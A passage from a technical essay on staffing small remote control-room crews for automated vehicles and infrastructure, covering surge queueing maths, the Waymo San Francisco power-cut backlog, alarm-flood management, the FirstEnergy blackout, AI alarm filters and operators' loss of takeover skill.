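To find the crew that can start every call within ten minutes, count the rounds that can begin in that time. They begin at zero, four and eight minutes, so each operator can start three calls. Forty calls divided by three is 13.3, which means 14 operators. In general:

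operators = calls / (1 + number of whole handling times that fit in the permitted wait), rounded up

The number of operators needed is sensitive to handling time, which tends to lengthen in a surge because the situation is unfamiliar. If each call took six minutes instead of four, each operator could start only two calls in ten minutes, and the crew would need 20 operators.

The queueing calculation misses all this because it assumes calls are independent. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a support centre for self-driving cars where calls are not independent. When a car meets a situation it can't handle, software simulates many ways the next moments could unfold and sends each one to a different remote operator, so a single car produces a large batch of tasks at once. They found the number of operators needed grows in direct proportion to the size of the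 batches, but more slowly than the rate at which batches arrive.

When units call independently, some call early and others call late. These differences partly cancel out, so the spare capacity a crew needs above the average grows only with the square root of the number of calls. Calls in a batch arrive together, so nothing cancels out, and doubling the size of a batch doubles the spare capacity needed.

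For batches of a fixed size n, a rough formula is:

operators = nλ/μ + z × √(n(n + 1)λ / 2μ)

Here λ is the rate at which batches arrive and μ is the rate at which one operator finishes calls. The first term is the average number of busy operators, and the second is the margin. The factor z sets the risk of overload, and is about 3.1 for a chance of one in a thousand. The formula gives these results for a large control centre:

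| Calls that arrive in the time one call takes | Average operators busy | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single calls | 100 | 131 |
| 10 batches of 10 | 100 | 173 |
| 20 batches of 10 | 200 | 303 |
| 10 batches of 20 | 200 | 342 |

The first two rows contain the same amount of work, but handling it in batches takes 42 more operators. Daw and colleagues warn that a planner who treats batches as just a higher arrival rate will always have too few operators. They offer this kind of approximation as a guide for intuition, since it works only when batches arrive often.

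Their batches come from one car, whereas in a surge many units each send one call, but the mathematics is the same as long as every call needs its own operator. For the ten American cities in their calculations, operators would be busy 73% to 87% of the time under the looser of two staffing targets. That is acceptable in queueing terms for a very large centre, because calls there rarely wait, but the 70% limit on human workload would still require more people.

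A target stated as a long-run probability can also mislead when surges are rare. Suppose the 40-unit surge happens once a year and the two operators need 80 minutes to clear it. The surge overloads them for only 0.015% of the year, so the crew easily meets a target of 99.9% even though it fails on the one day when the units need it. For rare events, the planner should choose the largest credible surge and calculate the wait directly.

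### Why pooling may not help

When calls are independent, one large team needs fewer people than several small ones, which is a common argument for central control rooms. If two operators in the example worked separately, with 50 units each, the mean wait would be 2.9 minutes. Sharing all 100 units would reduce it to 0.8 minutes at the same utilisation.

Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) found the same effect in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*. They reconstructed a day's motorway traffic in three Californian counties and calculated how many remote supervisors would be needed to watch self-driving cars merge at 1,097 places. One team for all three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, and the difference grew as the required reliability rose. But they used traffic from one ordinary Wednesday and assumed that arrivals were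 independent. Demand varied widely even on that day. In one scenario for Los Angeles County, an average of eight supervisors were busy, with a peak of 32.

The saving disappears in a surge. If 40 calls arrive, the last one waits 76 minutes whether two operators share all the calls or each answers 20 from her own 50 units.

Pooling helps when the shared cause affects only some of the pool. If all 40 calls come from one operator's region, she would need 156 minutes to reach the last one by herself, or 76 with her colleague's help. So it is better to pool units that have different weather, communication links and power supplies. Software is harder to separate, because a hundred units that run the same learned model or the same update share a cause wherever they are.

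Goodall cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated and needed help once in 397 hours. Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment. If an emergency made all of them request help at once, Boston would have more than seven requests for every operator in the country.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

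Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, close to the 50 units per operator in the two-operator example. The agents answer specific questions from a car's software instead of watching the cars, and the software may reject their advice.

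Outsiders can't calculate how busy the agents are, because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned in 2026, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). But the published totals are enough to estimate the most time agents can spend on each ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give over 400,000 rides in that time, or at least 34 per agent-hour. To stay below 70% utilisation, agents can spend no more than about 75 seconds per ride on average. That seems achievable on an ordinary day, when most rides presumably need little or no help.

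On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA) in its account of a city hearing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that they sometimes also ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On the day of a large power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and many of their requests for confirmation came at once. A backlog formed, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

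By the surge calculation, if 1,500 cars had each needed one four-minute answer and all 70 of Waymo's agents worldwide had worked only on San Francisco, the last cars would have waited 84 minutes. With one-minute answers, they would have waited 21. These are only illustrations, because the figure of 70 agents dates from two months later, the cars did not all stall at once, and Waymo has not published how long an answer takes. The real load may also have been heavier, because a car that gets its answer soon reaches another dark traffic light and may request help again, so calls keep coming for as long as the outage lasts.

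City officials said at the hearing on 2 March 2026 that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and that the city's own emergency crews moved at least two. They said Waymo cars had also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Officials complained that Waymo was slow to respond to the emergency services, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo said that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews. A staffing plan should therefore include the telephone calls that a surge brings, which also tend to be urgent.

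Waymo apologised, but at the hearing it declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of operators to vehicles was, or when it would have more capacity. It had published the worldwide totals two weeks earlier. Without knowing how long the blockages lasted, nobody outside the company can check whether its changes are enough.

One of those changes reduces the number of requests from the cars, which now receive information about regional power cuts to help them cross dark intersections. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system to rank problems by urgency. On the day itself, it suspended the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

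Reducing the calls was probably the only workable choice, because a surge of that size would need so many agents. But the company set up the confirmations so that a person would check doubtful situations, and the cars will now make more of those decisions alone during an emergency.

### What carries over to infrastructure

The San Francisco case shows that a crew with a workable ratio of agents to vehicles can still be far too small for a surge. That ratio does not apply to platforms or substations, because Waymo's agents answer narrow questions about a scene they can see, while a platform or substation operator may have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault from scratch. A grid operator also cannot suspend its service as a taxi company can.

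Infrastructure may be easier to oversee in one respect. Each stalled car needed its own response, but if 40 substations raise an alarm because one transmission line has failed, an operator who restores that line may clear all 40 alarms. The surge calculation applies only to calls that need separate work, so the planner should identify which shared causes have a common remedy.

For the rest, 14 permanent operators would be hard to justify. In the example they would be 6% busy on an ordinary day. A planner can bring the number down in several ways:

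- **One command for many units.** An operator who can put a whole group into a chosen state makes one decision instead of 40. This needs testing in advance, because a wrong command then reaches 40 units too.
- **Units that can wait.** If 30 of the 40 can reach a safe state and hold it for hours, only ten need an operator within ten minutes, and four operators are enough.
- **People close by.** Engineers in the same building can join the crew if they have current training and working log-ins. Staff who are on call at home will usually arrive after the ten minutes have passed.

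Shorter calls would reduce every number in these calculations, but the list leaves out hurrying operators because a quick answer may be wrong. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

### From seats to people

All these figures count operators on duty. Staffing one seat day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave, sickness and training. If those take 45 working days a year, each person is available for about 1,720 of the year's 8,760 hours, and the seat needs 5.1 people.

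The two-operator crew therefore needs a staff of just over ten, and the 14-operator crew would need 71. When a proposal specifies ten operators for 100 units, the planner should ask whether that means ten people on duty or ten on the payroll, since a payroll of ten may leave only two on duty at night.

The calculation also has to account for breaks. If each of the two operators takes an hour away from the desk during an eight-hour shift, one person works alone for a quarter of the shift. During those hours the remaining operator is busy 83% of the time, and the queue starts to build toward the 20-minute wait. Having a third trained person cover breaks avoids this. Where the law sets a minimum crew, the planner should check whether someone on a break counts toward it.

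## Designing alarms a small crew can act on

The staffing calculations mostly assume that operators notice when a unit needs help, but operators in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment often did not. Poor alarms can therefore cause an otherwise correct staffing plan to fail.

An alarm is a signal that requires timely action from the operator. Many signals that control systems present as alarms don't meet this definition. A message that a pump has started on schedule requires no action and belongs in a log. A warning that the grid will collapse in five seconds isn't an alarm either, because nobody can act on it in time.

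### How many alarms one operator can handle

Engineers judge alarm systems mainly by EEMUA 191, a guide that an association of industrial plant operators first published in 1999, and by two closely related standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682. The limits are guidelines for a single operator's desk:

| Measure | Guideline |
|---|---|
| New alarms in normal operation | About 6 an hour is acceptable, and about 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage |
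| Alarm flood | Starts when more than 10 alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when fewer than 5 do |
| Time spent in floods | Less than 1% |
| Alarms that stay active for over 24 hours | At most 10 (EEMUA 191) or 5 (IEC 62682) |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

The figures come from process plants on land. *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin* (Embergsrud, 2026), a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, cautions that they may not be the best ones for drillers' control cabins. A planner can check them against the crew's own work. If each alarm takes four minutes to deal with, six an hour keep an operator busy 40% of the time. Twelve an hour take up 80%, which is over the 70% ceiling for planning, so the upper figure is too high for alarms that take that long.

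An operator who oversees several units can quickly exceed the allowance of six alarms an hour, even if no single unit is unusually noisy. Ten units that each raise one alarm an hour give their operator ten. For 100 units to stay within the allowance, each can raise an alarm only about once every 17 hours. The 100 units in the staffing example raise 12.5 alarms an hour in total. Two operators would receive 6.25 each if every alarm went to only one desk. If every alarm sounds at both desks, each operator hears all 12.5.

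Owners can also give a crew more units to watch without knowing how much this adds to its alarm load. Equinor, the Norwegian energy company, runs the unmanned Valemon gas platform from a control room in Bergen. The same operators also watch the eleven turbines of the Hywind Tampen wind farm, which has its own screens and alarm system, maintained by a different part of the company. Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026), an audit report, found that Equinor had never added the wind farm's alarms to the platform's, so it did not know the operators' total load. Some of the wind farm's messages were also unclear to the people who had to act on them.

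In its audit *Equinor Johan Sverdrup control room* (2026), Havtil found that operators at the Johan Sverdrup oil field received too many new alarms to perceive and process in time, in both normal and critical situations. Their control room had taken on a second processing platform. Havtil ordered Equinor to reduce the alarms by 31 August 2027. The audit does not show how many of them came from the second platform, but a planner who adds units to an existing desk risks giving its operators more alarms than they can handle.

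### The flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Over the next five hours, operators struggled to keep part of the plant running. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel with no way out. The liquid escaped through the relief system into the flare line, where a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. These exploded, injuring 26 people.

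According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood. Even if the operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and act on each one.

Fewer alarms alone would not have been enough. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists screens that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators had several hundred signals about the fault's consequences, but the signal about its cause was false. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out would probably have revealed the shut valve hours earlier.

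### The alarm-management cycle

The standards describe a cycle of work that prevents such floods. It begins with an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm at the site, sets priority rules and target alarm rates, and names who may change or silence an alarm. Embergsrud's report covers 42 drillers' cabins run by ten contractors on the Norwegian shelf. Most of the contractors had no philosophy of their own and used the equipment supplier's specification. Such specifications mainly cover technical matters and leave out what operators need to do their work.

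Next, a team that includes operators justifies each proposed alarm by writing down its likely cause, the action to take, the time allowed and the consequence of doing nothing. The entries should match the crew's task list, and the team removes any alarm that has no action. The team also has to check that operators can understand the message. At Valemon, the alarm texts have mixed Norwegian and English since the platform started up in 2015, although company rules require Norwegian. A 2016 review reported the problem, and Equinor had still not fixed it ten years later.

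An alarm's priority should depend on how bad the consequence is and how soon it will come. Only about one in twenty alarms should be high priority, because priorities exist to help an operator choose between alarms. If a supplier marks every alarm on its machine as critical, the operator has to rank the alarms herself during an emergency.

One fault often sets off many alarms, so engineers suppress the redundant ones. When a compressor stops, for example, the system can hide the low-flow alarms that follow. If a measurement hovers around its limit, engineers can stop its alarm from repeating by leaving a gap between the value that triggers the alarm and the value that clears it. Operators may also need to silence alarms from a faulty sensor for a few hours.

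Each suppression needs an owner and an expiry date, because conditions change and people forget. Valemon's control system still had blocks, active since 2023, on safety functions connected to Heimdal, a neighbouring platform that no longer exists. Staff had also bypassed an automatic low-pressure shutdown on the water-injection system for several years, because the normal pressure had moved close to the limit and the shutdown kept stopping the plant. They had not assessed whether the plant still needed the shutdown or a different limit would do. Embergsrud asked the drilling contractors how many alarms they had hidden and received no figures.

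The next step is to measure the alarm load, which is often not done. Only about 24% of the drilling facilities had data on it. Some cabins had several systems besides the main drilling controls with their own alarms, but none measured the load from them. Most of the facilities that sent data had more long-standing alarms than their own rules allowed, and some of those rules allowed 80 low-priority ones. An operator with 80 long-standing alarms on display has to remember which ones are old to spot a new one.

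Ships are comparable to sites with small crews because many run their engine rooms unattended and call an engineer when something goes wrong. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, collected alarm records from 11 vessels over 2,000 days. Fewer than half met a benchmark of 30 alarms an hour, five times the acceptable average for one operator, according to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea*. On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods. The Maritime Executive's *LR Incessant Shipboard Alarms Can Be Solved With Clear Safety Benefits* (2026) reports that the highest daily count was about 2,600 alarms, on a cruise ship. That averages 108 an hour. Eleven ships are a small sample, but the finding about rest matters to any plan that relies on people on call at home.

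The last step is an audit, which should check whether anyone fixed the problems the measurements revealed. Norway's record on this is poor. Havtil's 2021 series covered 54 offshore facilities and plants on land, and its inspectors were still finding the same faults in 2026. At Martin Linge, another Equinor platform, the company told the regulator that it would close an internal exemption for its alarm system during 2023. It then extended the exemption five times, to 15 December 2026, according to Havtil's *Equinor Martin Linge process safety and technical safety*. Equinor also kept extending a 2023 exemption at Valemon without adding new measures.

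Participants at a meeting recorded in Human Factors in Control's *Practical experiences and best practice in human factors across various sectors* (2025) said that cleaning up an old alarm system takes a long time, and that operators who do it themselves have to fit it around their other duties. Planners should set aside time for this work before the crew shrinks, because a smaller crew will have less time for it.

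### Why operators stop responding

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that were false or needed no action. Even a very accurate detector can cause it when real danger is rare. The share of alarms that are real is:

share real = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, the share of checks in which there is real danger. The sensitivity s is the share of dangers that the detector catches, and f is the share of safe checks that set it off anyway. Suppose 1 check in 1,000 is truly dangerous, and the detector has 99% sensitivity and 1% false alarms:

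share real = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 9%

Out of 100,000 checks, 100 involve a dangerous condition, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms among the 99,900 checks where conditions are safe. About ten in eleven alarms are therefore false, so it is not unusual for an operator to investigate ten in a row and find nothing.

Better sensitivity barely helps. If the detector caught every danger, the share would still be 9%. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 50%. The frequency of checks matters as well. A detector that checks a unit every minute with 1% false alarms produces 0.6 of them an hour, so ten units use up the operator's whole allowance of six before anything real has happened. (This treats the checks as independent. In practice false alarms cluster, because a faulty sensor tends to stay faulty.)

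Requiring two detectors to agree before an alarm sounds can greatly reduce false alarms. If both have the figures above and their errors are independent, the pair catches 98% of dangers with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and about 91% of its alarms are real. Two detectors that read the same sensor provide little of this benefit.

People respond to alarms less often as the share of false ones rises, at least in the laboratory. James Bliss and colleagues (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. If an operator did the same when only 9% of alarms were real, and could not tell real alarms from false ones, she would ignore 91% of the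 real ones. However, 9% is well below the range tested, and students have less at stake than someone running a gas platform.

Evidence from real work is more encouraging. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Christopher Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close. About 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts, but the researchers found no sign that controllers ignored real alerts or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often begun to turn an aircraft before the alert sounded.

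The controllers could see the aircraft on radar and judge each alert, which probably explains much of the difference. A remote crew needs a similar way to check alarms. An operator can tolerate more false ones if she can check each within seconds against a camera or a second measurement. But if each check takes four minutes of searching through screens, she will soon start guessing which alarms are real.

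### FirstEnergy's silent failure

The operators of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had the opposite problem on 14 August 2003. Their alarm software stopped working and they took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. The blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation, gives the sequence:

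| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and soon afterwards the alarm software stalls |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company, AEP, phones about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator has no alarm for it and dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The computer running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines trips after touching a tree |
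| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The second line trips |
| 15:41 | The third line trips |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working |
| About 16:06 | The cascade begins |

The software had stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. After the restart, diagnostics showed every process running, so the computer staff believed they had fixed the fault. They didn't ask the control room whether alarms were coming through.

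FirstEnergy had no alarm for the failure of its alarm system. Automatic pages alerted its IT staff to each failed computer, but nobody told the operators. They took more than 90 minutes to suspect that the alarm system had failed, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

The rest of the system was still collecting valid measurements, and operators could have scanned them by hand if they had known they needed to. They had clues that something was wrong. Some wall charts had gone flat because their pens kept drawing the last valid reading, and screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds may at times have taken up to 59. Callers from a nuclear plant and neighbouring grids described line trips and possible overloads, but the operators judged these reports against their own screens, where nothing seemed wrong.

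The three lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they hit trees, so an overload alarm would not have warned of the trips. The operators needed the simpler alarm that reports a line as disconnected. With it, they would have had about an hour after the first trip to act before the cascade, which is a long time for a grid failure.

The regional coordinator, MISO, was also watching the grid and received alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment. The alarms named the circuit breaker but not the line it belonged to, which operators had to look up. The operators missed these alarms. A MISO analyst had also switched off the automatic trigger for a program that estimates the state of the grid so that he could repair a fault, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

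A test signal can catch this kind of silent alarm failure. Every minute or so, a separate device feeds a harmless artificial fault into the system at the point where measurements enter. If the matching alarm does not appear on the operator's screen within a set time, the device sounds its own warning in the control room. A signal that only confirmed that the program was running would have missed the frozen alarms after 15:08. The warning also has to go to the operators, because they must start checking the grid by hand. The next section covers how well people keep watch when no alarm sounds for hours.

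### AI that groups, ranks or hides alarms

AI seems well suited to handling alarm floods because a model can process 275 alarms in less time than a person needs to read one. It can group alarms that share a cause, rank them by urgency, or hide those it classifies as unimportant.

Grouping alarms is less risky than ranking or hiding them. If one failed line causes 40 alarms, a single entry with the line's name saves the operator a lot of reading, and she can still open the full list. The danger is that an unrelated fault at the same moment ends up in the same group. Ranking leaves every alarm on the screen, but nobody reads to the bottom during an alarm flood, so a low rank can have the same effect as hiding. If the model hides an alarm by mistake, the operator has no chance to correct it.

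There is little public evidence on how well such tools work in control rooms. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, an American government laboratory, has developed SEA-IT, an AI alarm tool for grid operators that runs on the control centre's own computers. In *Control Room of the Future*, a June presentation, Choi (2026) shows the tool's dashboard but gives no rate of missed or wrongly grouped alarms. Choi acknowledges that confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training. Extreme cases produce the worst alarm floods, and Choi also acknowledges that a model may meet some it has never seen.

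A useful test would replay past alarm floods and count how often the tool hid or buried an alarm that mattered. If a tool makes no such error in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 100 replays without an error, the rate could still be about 3%, and ruling out anything above 1% takes about 300 replays. Few companies have records of 300 serious floods, so most would have to share data or use simulators. The replays should also include faults that the developers haven't used to tune the tool.

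Even without such tests, we can estimate roughly how well a filter must work. At the Milford Haven rate of 250 alarms in ten minutes, a filter that hides 95% leaves 12 or 13, which is still a flood. If five of the 250 matter and the filter has an independent 1% chance of hiding each, it has about a 5% chance of hiding at least one of them. Two people reading an alarm every few seconds would almost certainly do worse, so an imperfect filter is probably better than none for a crew already facing floods of that size.

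A filter is harder to justify when it tends to fail at the same time as the automation it is supposed to check. Suppose an AI controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 decisions, and the filter hides the resulting alarm one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous mistake goes unannounced once in 100,000 decisions. If half of the controller's mistakes come from a bad data feed that also makes the filter hide the alarm, this happens about once in 2,000 decisions, or fifty times as often. Ordinary tests of the filter by itself would not reveal the problem.

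For this reason, a short list of alarms should bypass the AI and have fixed limits and, where possible, their own sensors and wiring. For a grid, obvious candidates are frequency, line disconnections and loss of communication. The crew should also review a sample of the alarms the AI filter has hidden every week, and test the filter with artificial faults, as they do the rest of the alarm system.

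When the AI filter fails, the unfiltered alarms should return to the screen. An operator who has worked for months with a filtered list then suddenly faces all the alarms, perhaps during the event that broke the filter. The underlying alarm system therefore has to be manageable without AI, which requires people to review alarms one by one and remove those they can't justify. This work is slow, and owners may be tempted to buy a filter instead. Embergsrud found that several drilling facilities had installed software for analysing alarms and never used it, so buying a tool doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work.

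### How sure an AI should be before it calls a person

An AI that supervises equipment has to decide when a doubtful situation is worth a call. If it calls at the slightest doubt, it causes alarm fatigue. If it waits until it is nearly certain, it misses dangers. The detector from the base-rate example shows how the two trade off. For each threshold, the table gives the expected results of 100,000 checks, of which 100 are dangerous:

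| The AI calls if it puts the chance of danger at or above | False calls | Dangers missed | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| 1% | 238 | 3 | 29% |
| 10% | 42 | 9 | 68% |
| 50% | 7 | 20 | 92% |

The calculation assumes that the AI's scores for safe and dangerous cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and that its stated probabilities are accurate. Real detectors will give different numbers, but the pattern holds generally. In this example, a 50% threshold misses a fifth of the dangers, although it sounds cautious for the AI to call whenever danger is more likely than not.

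The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless call:

threshold = cost of a needless call / (cost of a needless call + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the AI should call an operator once the probability of danger reaches 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1%. A 50% threshold is right only if the two errors are equally bad, but missing a gas leak is almost certainly worse than wasting a few minutes of an operator's time.

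Besides taking up those few minutes, a needless call delays other calls and makes the operator slower to believe the next one. This harm grows with the number of units per operator, so a company that cuts its crew has a reason to raise the threshold and accept more missed dangers. Waymo moved in that direction when it changed its software after the San Francisco power cut. A proposal for a small crew should state the threshold, the expected calls per hour and the expected misses together, because a company can make any one of them look good by letting the others get worse.

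The AI's probabilities also need checking. Of the situations it rated at 10%, about one in ten should have turned out to be dangerous. When dangers are rare, this check takes months of records, including records of cases in which the AI did not call anyone, and it reveals little about kinds of fault that have never occurred. The fixed alarms that bypass the filter should therefore call a person however confident the AI is that nothing is wrong.

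Waiting for more evidence can make the AI more certain, but it uses up the time budget. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, the operator had 80 seconds to spare, so the AI could wait at most that long before it should call her, even if it was still unsure. For slower problems, the AI can put uncertain cases on a list that the operator reviews once an hour. This avoids interrupting her, but it suits only cases that can safely wait until the next review and still leave her enough time to act.

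## Keeping operators able to notice failures and take over

An operator can receive an alarm in time and still be unable to respond effectively. Taking over control from the automation depends on attention, knowledge and skill, all of which fade while the automation is working well. A staffing plan doesn't show this loss, because the same qualified person is still on duty.

### The work that automation leaves behind

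*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about process plants, is the classic account of the problem. Bainbridge argues that designers who see people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard tasks, and the operator no longer stays in practice by doing the easy ones.

Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong with the process and unusual actions are needed. This demands more skill than usual from operators whose skills automation has weakened.

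Bainbridge thinks it is impossible for an operator to monitor some aspects of the automation. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's decision.

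### How a competent operator loses the ability to intervene

Long periods of successful automation can lengthen every step in the time test, from detection to action.

Operators are more likely to miss failures when little happens, because their attention fades. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour. This limit matters most for crews watching something like a row of quiet platforms, and less for a desk that sends instructions to power stations every few minutes. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can do most of the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail, as FirstEnergy's did.

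Diagnosis takes longer because the operator's picture of the system goes out of date. Besides the current readings, an operator in active control knows which pump has been troublesome, what she expects in the next hour and what she plans to do about it. According to Bainbridge, operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, the operator had ten minutes in total and found the cause in three. An operator who hasn't been following that part of the network can't rebuild her picture in three minutes, so she acts on whatever she can see immediately.

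Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and a controller keeps opening the inlet valve further to hold the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. The operator learns of the problem late, with no earlier trend in the level to help her explain it. Bainbridge proposes that the automation report unusual movements of its own controls as well as unusual readings.

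Trust affects whether operators intervene. An operator who has checked 500 recommendations and found no errors may reasonably see the next check as a waste of time, especially when she has other work to do. But by the 3/n rule used earlier for alarm filters, the error rate could still be about 0.6%, which is nearly two errors a day if the system makes 300 decisions a day. The 500 cases also come mostly from ordinary days, so they are weaker evidence of how the system performs in unusual conditions.

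Finally, an operator who only monitors a process gets worse at controlling it by hand. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge notes that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. When the output swings, she may not be able to tell whether the equipment is faulty or she misjudged her correction.

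A small crew gets very little practice from real events. If each of 100 units needs a serious takeover once in ten years, the crew handles ten a year. Staffing two seats around the clock takes about ten people, so each operator handles about one a year. If there are 20 equally common kinds of serious fault, an operator meets any particular kind about once in 20 years.

The first crew after automation usually does better than this suggests because its members used to run the plant by hand. Their successors will lack that experience, so planners should be careful with proposals that cite several good years under former manual operators.

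### What laboratory experiments found

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules taken from human experts, and then had the software fail. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the low awareness was the shift from actively working on the task to passively watching it. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

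The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if a result improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsens with every step.

| Result | Experiments that measured it | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
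| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. This trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across that boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. The second figure comes from at most six experiments, so its exact size means little.

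Software labelled "advisory" may show the operator which lines are close to their limits and leave the choice of action to her, or it may rank the possible actions. Ranking them takes over part of the choice, even though she still carries out the action, and on this evidence software that does so is the riskier of the two when it fails.

The individual experiments disagree considerably. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people work with several levels of automation that sometimes failed. According to the meta-analysis, more automation went with better awareness and a heavier workload in that experiment, the opposite of the general trend. In research on cars, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed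 on whether partial automation changes drivers' workload and whether it makes them look away from the road more.

Another limitation is that 14 of the 18 pooled experiments used students and only three used experts. The researchers found no sign that experts were better protected, but three experiments are too few to tell. None of the 18 experiments included training in which participants experienced the automation failing, so the results may be too pessimistic for a crew that drills regularly.

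Jamieson and Skraaning discuss the same 18 experiments and raise a more basic objection. They doubt that data from them can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They may well be right about exact predictions. A planner can still treat the direction of the effect as a warning, but has to measure the takeover times for a staffing plan with the actual crew and equipment.

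### Supervising ferries from the shore

One experiment comes closer to the work of a small remote crew. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, had 32 people, half of them licensed navigators and half regular video game players, supervise simulated passenger ferries on a canal in Trondheim. After the operator had watched for 5 or 30 minutes, a ferry stopped to let one boat pass and ended up in the path of another, which would hit it unless the operator took over.

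The researchers varied the time available, the number of ferries under supervision, and whether the system warned the operator that it needed help. These are the shares of takeovers that came in time:

| Time available | Ferries supervised | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 1 or 3 | 100% | 100% |

Everyone took over in time when they had 60 seconds, even without a warning, but nobody did with 20 seconds, three ferries and no warning. Each figure comes from a small sample, so the 75% could easily have been 50% or 90%, but the contrast between the extremes is more convincing.

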